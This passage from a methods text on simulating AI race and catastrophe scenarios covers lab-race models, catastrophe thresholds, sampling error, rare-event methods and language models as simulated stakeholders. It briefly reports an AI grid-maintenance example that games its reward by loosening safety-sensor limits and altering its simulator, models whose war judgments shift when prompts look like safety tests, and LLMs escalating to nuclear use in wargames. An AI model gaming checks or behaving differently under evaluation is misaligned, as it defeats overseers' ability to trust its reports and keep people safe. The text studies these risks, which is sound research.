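So far, neither laboratory has reacted to the other. Now suppose that a laboratory feels it has fallen behind if it was careful while its rival was fast, so its $g$ rises to 1.5 for the next step. If it knows only the average $d$, its probability of moving fast rises from 0.636 to 0.826, which makes its odds of doing so 2.7 times as high. The fullest regressions in the human experiment suggest a weaker reaction, with odds of choosing Unsafe about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice.

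In the run traced above, feedback would make B's second move fast, because B's number, 0.80959, is low enough for a fast move with feedback but too high without it. The run would still end in catastrophe at the same step, because A caused the accident.

The state must now record whether a laboratory has just fallen behind. Let $u_k$ be the probability of surviving $k$ more steps if neither has, and $v_k$ the probability if one has. Write $q$ for the higher probability of moving fast and $w=1-d$ for the probability that a fast move causes no catastrophe. Then $u_0=v_0=1$ and

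$$u_{k+1}=\big[p^2w^2+(1-p)^2\big]u_k+2p(1-p)w\,v_k,$$

$$v_{k+1}=\big[pqw^2+(1-p)(1-q)\big]u_k+\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]w\,v_k.$$

The probability of catastrophe is $1-u_3$. If the laboratories know only the average, it is 7.7 percent in the mild world and 33.9 percent in the dangerous one. The table gives the overall figures for all four combinations.

| What the laboratories know | No feedback | Feedback |
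|---|---|---|
| The true $d$ | 8.5% | 8.7% |
| Only the average | 12.4% | 13.0% |

Hiding $d$ adds about four percentage points, with or without feedback, while feedback adds about half a point at most. The order in which the analyst makes the two changes therefore hardly matters here, but it can matter in other cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the extra risk from racing between the contest for a prize and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. In the baseline, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

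A stronger reaction wouldn't change the ranking either. Even if a laboratory that had fallen behind always moved fast at the next step, the overall probability would be only 13.4 percent. The effect is small partly because the race is short and feedback can't affect the first step. But it would also be modest in a long race. With $g$ rising to 1.5, the share of fast moves would settle at about 68 percent, compared with 64 percent without feedback. Other kinds of feedback could matter more, such as one that made both laboratories speed up after any fast move.

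The choice rule also affects the value of information. Suppose the laboratories always take the action with the higher expected reward, and there is no feedback. If they know $d$, they always move fast in the mild world and never in the dangerous one, so the overall risk is 9.1 percent. If they know only the average, they always move fast, and the risk is 18.5 percent. In both cases, perfect decision-makers do worse than error-prone ones. In the second case, errors help because they sometimes lead the laboratories to move carefully when their beliefs favour moving fast.

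### Danger, progress and warnings

The laboratories learn from information about $d$ how dangerous it is to move fast, but information about who is ahead can make disaster more likely. In the older race model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn from 0 to 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, both choose full safety. The probability of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both.

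Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover a large gap, but may compete harder when they discover they are close.

The two kinds of information can arrive together, because the laboratory best placed to discover a danger is often the one furthest ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, for instance by patching vulnerable software. A rival also learns from it that moving fast is risky and that the sender has probably made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. The incentive to catch up can outweigh the reason for caution, so the rival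 sometimes accelerates even though it believes the warning.

The two-laboratory model gives a rough estimate of how large that effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of a warning. Suppose the warning reveals the true $d$ but also raises $g$ for both laboratories. Once $g$ reaches about 1.7, the overall probability of catastrophe is back to 12.4 percent, the same as without the warning.

Ding nevertheless finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident if the sender's only reward is the protection the warnings bring. The sender would also suffer in an accident, so it would stay silent if it expected the rival's reaction to cancel out that protection. Paying laboratories to publish warnings removes this safeguard, because a laboratory may then publish for the money. Ding concludes that a subsidy minimises accident risk only if the sender has little to lose in an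 accident, and that even then the subsidy should be limited.

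## Estimating the probability of catastrophe from many runs

To estimate the probability of catastrophe from an ensemble, the analyst must first decide which runs count as catastrophes. This was easy in the two-laboratory example, because each run either contained an accident or didn't. Most scenario models record outcomes such as deaths, money lost and who holds power, which the harm measure combines into a score. Run $j$ counts as a catastrophe if its harm score $H_j$ is at least a threshold $c$, so $h_j$ is 1 when $H_j\ge c$ and 0 otherwise.

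### Where to draw the line

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts counted harm as catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds AI-specific safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

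The alternatives are not equally bad. Treating the first two as equal implies that a life is worth 100,000 dollars, far less than rich countries assume when they set safety rules. The paper suggests that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A program also needs a band for every loss, but the paper's summary of its scale leaves a gap between severe harm, which ends at 10 billion dollars, and catastrophic harm, which starts at 100 billion.

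Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The paper gives the threshold as a reason for the gap, but it may not explain all of it because different people answered those questions. The study also didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the 24 risks ends in catastrophe, and this can't be calculated from the separate figures because the risks probably share causes. An ensemble can estimate it directly by counting the runs with at least one catastrophe, so that a run with two is counted only once.

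Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define catastrophe without counting deaths or dollars. They score outcomes from −1 to 1 by how much people want them and set two baselines. The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best average score that an AI can achieve if it knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, so the world stays about as good as it was. The "primordial value" $\bar V$ is the best average score when a highly capable AI pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. It is close to zero, because the AI rearranges the world for its own purposes. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two:

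$$\bar V+\tfrac12\bar\sigma\le V^\dagger\le V_0,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score in the second case.

Their example is an AI that maintains an energy grid's software. $V_0$ is the value of the grid as people run it today. If the AI is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests, it may loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator. These changes risk a catastrophic blackout.

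The same run can be a catastrophe under one definition but not the other. If AI causes two million deaths but also cures diseases that would have killed twenty million people, the run is a catastrophe by the experts' definition but may not be one by the performance threshold. The threshold applies to an average over possible outcomes, so an analyst who uses it to classify single runs is adapting it.

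A further choice is whether the catastrophe has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a civilisation-scale catastrophe $C$ from existential endpoints $E$, such as extinction, that may follow it:

$$\Pr(E)=\Pr(C)\Pr(E\mid C)+\Pr(E\text{ and not }C).$$

The last term covers futures in which people permanently lose control without any single disaster. An analyst who counts only disasters assumes that these futures have zero probability.

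Changing the death toll that counts as a catastrophe can change the estimated probability by orders of magnitude. In the two-laboratory model with feedback, 13 percent of runs contain an accident when the laboratories know only the average danger. Suppose each accident kills at least 10,000 people, and the chance that it kills more than $x$ is $\sqrt{10{,}000/x}$.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Probability | Expected number in 10,000 runs |
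|---|---|---|
| Any accident | 13% | 1,300 |
| More than 1 million deaths | 1.3% | 130 |
| More than 800 million deaths | 0.046% | About 5 |

The program should save the amount of harm in each run, not just a 1 or a 0 for whether the run ended in catastrophe, so that readers can apply their own threshold without running the model again.

### Sampling error

With $N$ independent runs, the estimate and its standard error are

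$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N h_j,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If the model's true probability of catastrophe is $p=13$ percent, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so about 95 percent of such estimates would fall within roughly two points of $p$. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

For rare events, the standard error has to be small compared with $p$. A standard error of one percentage point is tolerable when $p$ is 13 percent but useless when $p$ is 0.01 percent. The relative error is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of catastrophes in $N$ runs. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 catastrophes, which takes about a million runs when $p$ is 0.01 percent. For the three thresholds in the table, the same relative error would require about 670, 7,600 and 217,000 runs.

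If no run ends in catastrophe, the estimated probability is zero, and the formula wrongly gives an error of zero as well. The probability of seeing no catastrophe in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/N$. So a thousand runs without a catastrophe are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication.

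The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. If one version of a model has no catastrophes in 1,000 runs and another has none in 10,000, the first version's limit is ten times higher, although nothing suggests that the second is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that multiplying several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

These formulas require independent runs. Under nested sampling, runs from the same start share its parameters, so they are not independent. In the example, ten starts with 100 runs each would give a standard error of about 3.5 points rather than 1.1.

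Running a simulation more times reduces only the sampling error. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing leads to catastrophe 75 percent of the time and a common rule for all labs cuts this to 5.8 percent, a gap of 69 points. If the assumed danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the figures become 25 and 3.8 percent, a gap of 21 points. A million simulated races would measure either gap almost exactly, but would provide no evidence about which assumption is right or whether the model has the right actors and rules (structural uncertainty).

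### Rare catastrophes

When catastrophes are too rare for ordinary sampling, importance sampling makes the dangerous draws more common and then corrects for having done so. The program draws from a new distribution and gives each run a weight:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N w_jh_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\text{probability of the draws under the model}}{\text{probability under the new distribution}}.$$

Suppose one world in 1,000 is dangerous, 30 percent of runs in dangerous worlds end in catastrophe, and runs in other worlds never do. The true probability of catastrophe is 0.03 percent, and ordinary sampling needs about 333,000 runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10 percent. If the program instead draws the dangerous world half the time, each run there has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Out of 1,000 runs, about 150 end in catastrophe, so the estimate is about 150 × 0.002/1,000, which is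 again 0.03 percent. With this method, about 570 runs are enough for a relative error of 10 percent.

The method can fail badly if the analyst has misjudged where the danger lies. Suppose the analyst has overlooked a 0.03 percent chance of catastrophe in ordinary worlds, which raises the true probability to 0.06 percent. If the program draws the dangerous world 99 percent of the time, only about ten runs in 1,000 draw an ordinary world, and more than 99 times out of 100 none of those ten ends in catastrophe. The estimate then comes out near 0.03 percent, half the true figure, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the rare set of 1,000 runs where an ordinary world does end in catastrophe, that single run has a weight of about 100 and pushes the estimate to about 10 percent. The estimates are still right on average, but their variance is about 50 times that of ordinary sampling. *Splitting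 for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that examples much worse than ordinary Monte Carlo are not hard to find.

Splitting leaves the model's probabilities alone. When a run reaches a state on the way to disaster, the program makes copies of it and continues each one with fresh random draws, counting each copy for less than a full run. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) writes the rare probability as a product of probabilities that aren't rare. For three stages $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$, where $B_3$ is the catastrophe,

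$$p=\Pr(B_1)\Pr(B_2\mid B_1)\Pr(B_3\mid B_2).$$

Suppose a laboratory hides a dangerous test result with probability 10 percent, the regulator then fails to notice with probability 5 percent, and the last safeguard then fails with probability 2 percent. The probability that all three happen is one in 10,000. Simulating each stage separately with 7,700 partial runs, about 23,000 in total, estimates this probability with a relative error of 10 percent, provided that how a run reached a stage doesn't affect what happens next. Ordinary sampling needs a million runs for the same accuracy.

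Splitting needs an importance function, a score for how close each state is to the catastrophe. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) illustrates this with coin tosses, where the rare event is three heads and the score is the number of heads so far. It is hard to find a good score for a complicated system. Counting failed safeguards may not be enough, because catastrophe can depend on timing. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that breaks down between its last inspection and a system error.

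### Comparing two interventions on the same draws

Analysts often care less about the probability of catastrophe than about how much a law or a treaty would change it. They can simulate the world with and without the measure, using the same random draws for both. With $M$ matched pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac1M\big[\mathrm{Var}(h^{(1)})+\mathrm{Var}(h^{(0)})-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h^{(1)},h^{(0)})\big],$$

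where $h^{(1)}$ is the outcome with the measure and $h^{(0)}$ the outcome without it. If the same bad luck hurts both versions, the covariance is positive and the variance falls.

Suppose a measure stopped laboratories in the two-laboratory model from speeding up after they fall behind, and this lowered the probability of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. If the versions with and without the measure use separate random draws, it takes about 34,000 runs of each before this difference is twice its standard error. If each pair of runs shares the same draws, roughly 800 pairs are enough. The measure only ever makes the laboratories more careful, so every run that ends in catastrophe with it also does so without it, and only about one pair in 200 has different outcomes.

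This works only if each random number is used for the same purpose in both versions. Most programs take numbers in order from a single stream, so one extra draw shifts all the later ones. The run traced earlier avoided this problem by setting aside four numbers for every step, whether or not it used them. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the problem with a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The program makes one extra draw per recipient to check whether the vaccine worked. It never works, but the extra draws change which numbers later infections and recoveries use, so the histories with and without the placebo diverge as if it had an effect.

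The average over many runs is still correct for each version, but the pairs no longer match. Buffalo and colleagues fix this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "laboratory B, step 2, accident". An earlier method, described by Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), gives each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers. This method cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold in some applications.

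Even correct matching can make the comparison less precise if draws that help one version hurt the other, because the covariance is then negative. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) points out that, outside a limited class of models, the only way to check the gain is to repeat the runs without matching.

### Ten draws for 3,950 games

Even when draws are matched between versions, many different draws are still needed. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of the climate game described earlier, again with six players, 40 units each and ten rounds of payments. If a group missed its target of 120 units, a lottery with a known probability $p$ decided whether everyone lost all their remaining money.

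Every combination of conditions had ten games, numbered one to ten, and the lottery draw depended only on that number, so all 3,950 games used the same ten draws. By chance, every draw was below 0.47, which happens about once in 1,900 sets of ten. When a group missed the target, catastrophe followed if the draw was below the risk $p$, so every group that missed at a risk of 50 percent or more lost everything.

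In the main set of 550 games, 143 missed the target and 96 of those ended in catastrophe, compared with 69 expected from their risk levels. If each game had used a separate draw, the standard deviation would have been about 4.4, so the count was about six standard deviations too high. The games shared ten draws, and playing more games with the same draws would not have corrected the excess.

Huynh and colleagues noticed this and based their results on expected payoffs. A player who has paid in $x$ units keeps $40-x$ if the group reaches the target, and has an expected payoff of $(1-p)(40-x)$ if it doesn't. The rules fix $p$, so these payoffs can be calculated without drawing the lottery. The realised payoffs would have penalised models for missing the target more heavily than the stated risks justified. The players never saw the draws, so their choices were unaffected.

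The same trick works in a scenario model wherever the probability of the final step is known. In the two-laboratory model without feedback, the program can simulate only the moves and score each run by the probability that those moves cause an accident. This gives the same precision with about a ninth as many runs.

### Which uncertain inputs matter most

Once the ensemble exists, an analyst usually wants to know which unknowns are responsible for the spread in its results. Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of an output $Y$ among the inputs. Its two main quantities, as *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) explains, are the first-order and total-order Sobol' indices:

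$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

$S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of input $X_i$. $T_i$ is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except $X_i$. $T_i$ is larger than $S_i$ when $X_i$ matters in combination with other inputs. A standard design requires $N(k+2)$ model evaluations for $k$ inputs, or 9,000 for seven inputs and $N=1{,}000$.

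*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the idea to the yes-or-no question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, with no more chips or human researchers. In the model, this is possible only if two rates of return both exceed 1. The first, for efficiency, depends on how fast AI gets more research out of the same computing power. The second, for capability, depends on how fast AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, each with a wide range.

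The acceleration occurs in 49 percent of draws. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, and learning all the other inputs would resolve 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent depends on how the inputs combine, as one would expect when two conditions must hold together. When Tadepalli sorts the draws by efficiency progress, the share with an acceleration rises from zero in the slowest fifth to 85 percent in the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so Tadepalli treats the need to measure it better as the main conclusion, ahead of the 49 percent figure.

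The ranking depends on how widely the analyst let each input vary. A narrower range for efficiency would have reduced its share without any change in how the model works.

Chance within each run makes sensitivity analysis harder. In the two-laboratory model with feedback, the danger of a fast move, $d$, accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance in whether a run ends in catastrophe, and luck accounts for the rest. But $d$ accounts for all of the variance in the probability of catastrophe between starts. This second figure is more useful for deciding what to research, but it requires enough runs per start to estimate each probability. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) lists built-in chance, the choice of output and limits on repetition among the obstacles for agent-based models. Most methods also assume that inputs are independent.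 If weak safeguards and an understaffed regulator have a common cause, they aren't independent, and the indices no longer divide the variance cleanly. Shapley effects are an alternative that can handle such inputs.

### What the bad runs have in common

A sensitivity index identifies an important input but not the values at which things go wrong. Scenario discovery searches for those values. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as defining a scenario by the set of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

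The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every run, with one dimension for each input.
2. Try cutting a thin slice off each side, and make the cut that most improves the box, usually by raising the share of bad runs inside.
3. Repeat, which produces a series of smaller and smaller boxes.
4. Choose a box by weighing its coverage (the share of all bad runs that it contains) against its density (the share of its runs that are bad).

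EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies this to data from an energy study by Ben Bryant and Rob Lempert, in which 89 of 882 runs were bad. The smallest box, which limited six inputs, contained only bad runs but missed half of them. A looser box needed only three conditions: little biomass available, demand that responds weakly to price, and a high price for backup supplies. It held 11 percent of the runs, with 76 percent coverage and 72 percent density. The algorithm could not find an acceptable second box for the remaining 21 bad runs.

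Some conditions in a box may be due to chance in the sample. The software checks for this by repeating the search on ten resampled sets of runs. Those three conditions appeared in all ten searches, while a condition on the yield of one fuel process appeared in only two.

*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) trains a statistical model on the simulated runs and uses it to label many more points for PRIM, which reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 percent on average. CART, an alternative to PRIM, divides the whole input space into separate regions. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often achieves better coverage and density, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

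*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal, recommends these tools for AI governance, where its author knew of nobody using them. They seem to suit the subject because a box gives the conditions under which a plan fails without anyone having to estimate how likely those conditions are. A box's coverage, however, depends on how the analyst sampled. In the two-laboratory model with feedback, the dangerous world is a box with a density of 34 percent and a coverage of 52 percent. If the program drew both worlds equally often, the density would stay the same but the coverage would rise to 81 percent.

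## Language models in the role of stakeholders

The companies and governments described so far followed formulas that an analyst wrote. In a newer method, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plays the stakeholder. The analyst describes a role and a situation in a prompt, and the model replies with an action. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), for example, describes a crisis game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone. Each turn, ChatGPT received instructions to weigh Russia's strategic priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, and to give a single Russian response.

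The prompt replaces both the reward and the choice rule. Often a second language model, the adjudicator, replaces the transition rule: it reads what everyone did and writes what happens next. One step of the loop becomes

$$a_t^i\sim M(\,\cdot\mid\rho_i,o_t^i),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim J(\,\cdot\mid\rho_J,s_t,a_t).$$

Here $M$ is the language model, $\rho_i$ is the prompt that describes stakeholder $i$, and $o_t^i$ is what that stakeholder can see, including the history so far. $J$ is the adjudicator, and $\rho_J$ is its set of instructions. The reward $r_i$ no longer appears, but the prompt may describe in words what the stakeholder wants.

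### What the analyst gains and loses

A company in the Safe-or-Unsafe race has only two possible actions. A language model playing the company could propose a merger, leak a rival's test results or ask the government for new rules, even if the analyst never thought of these moves. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses open-ended wargames of this kind, in which actions and their outcomes are described in ordinary language.

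Language models also give reasons for their choices. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from 21 simulated nuclear crises, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An analyst can search this reasoning for hypotheses, but a model may give a reason that had little to do with its choice.

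But the analyst no longer has a reward that anyone can inspect. In the two-laboratory example, the analyst could easily double each laboratory's loss from a catastrophe, from 20 to 40, and calculate the effect. The instruction "you care twice as much about catastrophe" in a prompt has no known numerical equivalent.

With a language model, the analyst also can no longer calculate exact probabilities. Under the logit rule, a formula showed that a patient company picked Unsafe in 2.8 percent of rounds. With a language model, the analyst has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Estimating a probability of 2.8 percent with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 3,500 answers for a single state. If the replies are open-ended, someone must also decide which ones count as the same action.

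### Who decides what happens next

If a laboratory offers its regulator a seat on its safety board, no table of transition probabilities covers the result, so somebody has to judge it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies lessons from traditional wargames to AI judges, treats adjudicators as dominant players rather than impartial controllers. An adjudicator that usually lets laboratories win their regulators over will produce different histories from one that doesn't, and this tendency won't appear in any list of parameters.

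Adjudicators can also make simple bookkeeping mistakes. If an adjudicator updates the state correctly at 98 percent of steps and its errors are independent, about 30 percent of runs with 18 monthly steps will contain at least one error, and all later steps will build on it.

A safer design leaves as much as possible to ordinary code. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the language models only choose between Safe and Unsafe, while a program calculates progress, payoffs and setbacks. The program should also draw a random number to decide whether an accident with a 2 percent probability happens, because a language model making that decision may not report an accident in 2 percent of runs. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) add that convincing role-play isn't enough, because outcomes depend on the simulated environment as well as on the agents' messages.

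### Simulated nuclear crises

Most tests of language models as stakeholders concern war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024), an influential early study, simulated eight nations run by language models without human oversight. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions one used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared teams simulated by language models with 214 national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. The two groups' choices overlapped considerably, but the models could be more aggressive.

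Payne's tournament is more recent and more elaborate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a side's action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that side was told it was accidental.

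*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95 percent of Payne's games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. According to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a tactical strike. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but in all 21 games they never used any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

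Deadlines changed which models won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one.

These two reversals are partly the same result, because the two models played six of the games against each other. The deadline was also part of the scenario, so games with and without one differed in other ways. The 21 games covered at most half of the 42 possible combinations of seven scenarios and six pairings, counting each model against itself. The tournament is good evidence that language models can escalate to nuclear use in many settings, but weak evidence about the effect of a deadline.

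### Do the models choose as people do?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares the decisions of six language models with those of groups of MBA students in the United States. The students had taken part in four simulations, about the Middle East, US–China–Taiwan tensions, the Arctic, and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings and menus of three to six actions. In the first round, they picked the students' action 25 to 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent.

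Picking at random from three to six actions would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so the second-round figures are hardly better than chance. The fall in agreement may be smaller than it looks, because agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation, which had only one round. Its absence would lower the later figures even if nothing else changed. Each actor's choices also came from a single group of students, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did.

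All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, but their explanations emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and contained little adversarial reasoning. ChatGPT 5.2 stayed comparatively steady, whereas GPT-5.2 won most of its deadline games in Payne's nuclear tournament. A model's record in one simulation may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will play in another.

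*Humans Are More Diverse* offers a closer comparison, because its models played the same Safe-or-Unsafe race as the people in the experiment described earlier. It compares 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
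| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was within two points of the human average, but its choices depended on different factors, which an analyst who checked only the average would have missed. When the researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's previous move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

The models also varied less than people did. A clustering program sorted the sequences into eleven patterns, leaving about an eighth unsorted. People's sequences appeared in all eleven patterns, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe. An ensemble that uses the same model for every company may therefore leave out kinds of behaviour that real decision-makers would show.

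This can reverse a conclusion about policy. Claude Opus 5 picked Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high, whereas people, as described earlier, responded only weakly to the maximum risk. A simulation with Claude Opus 5 playing the laboratories would therefore suggest that informing developers of a danger makes them careful. The human data give much less reason to expect that.

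Small pilots tested two of the models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano picked Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model shows a steady trend, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

In the pilots, GPT-5-nano without a persona picked Unsafe more often when it was last in the race (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). With a risk-seeking persona, it did so more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Leading may not have caused the extra risk-taking, because a player that often picks Unsafe moves faster and so tends to end up in front.

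### Checking that a player understands the game

A language model can return a valid action without understanding the situation. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore includes an audit in which the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 685 questions about the race. This small model was not one of the seven models.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
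| Score the end of a race | 53% |
| Work out the current state from the history | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Qwen applied the rules correctly but couldn't keep track of the race. A run with such a player would still look normal, because every move would be legal. Larger models would probably do better, but the audit didn't include the seven main models, so how well they kept track of the race is unknown.

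Any simulation with language models could include a similar test. Before the first run, the analyst can ask each player who is ahead, what each action would lead to and what happens if the race ends now, then compare the answers with the program's records. If a model fails, its behaviour may still be worth describing, but the analyst shouldn't call it strategy.

### Why repeated runs differ

Some of the variation between runs comes from sampling. A language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a score $z_w$ and picks it with probability

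$$\Pr(w)=\frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. This is the logit rule with $1/\tau$ in place of $\lambda$, but the scores belong to words, not to a stakeholder's gains and losses. A higher temperature makes the text more random and doesn't represent a more error-prone company. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the word with the highest score, so repeated runs come out nearly identical. That agreement reflects the setting and shows nothing about how reliable the answer is.

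The wording of a game can change how a model plays it, even when the rules stay the same. *Humans Are More Diverse* presented the race to Qwen as eight different stories, and Qwen's share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third across them. The paper also tested a version that replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Qwen had failed a comprehension test for the version with letters, so this result shows only how sensitive its output was to wording.

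Small effects of wording can grow during a run. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a card with the immediate consequences of each action already worked out. Only 3.3 percent of first-round choices changed, but the overall share of Unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent. The uncertainty ranges for these two shares overlap.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) rules out such feedback by giving nine models the same fixed history of nine rounds and asking only for the tenth move. Only the prompt's language varies. The rest of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", indicates that models recommend a nuclear strike less often when asked in Japanese. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgments about war also change when the prompt looks like a safety test.

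Models from the same family also differ. GPT-5.4-nano picked Unsafe three times as often as the older GPT-5-nano, so results can go out of date quickly. Payne's February 2026 paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, and by August researchers were testing Claude Sonnet 5.

Personas have the largest effect. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious of six levels to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But human players' own taste for risk had almost no relation to how they played. An analyst who assigns a "risk-seeking" persona therefore largely determines the result, and shouldn't present it as a discovery about risk-seeking executives.

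With so many sources of variation, a single run per condition is weak evidence. Suppose a model escalates in half of all runs, with or without a treaty. If we compare one run with the treaty to one run without it, the outcomes will differ half the time, and in those cases the treaty will seem to have had an effect.

Repeating a single prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an analyst writes $K$ equivalent prompts and runs each $N$ times. If the true rate of escalation averages $\bar p$ across all such prompts, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between them, the variance of the estimated average is

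$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-\sigma^2}{KN}.$$

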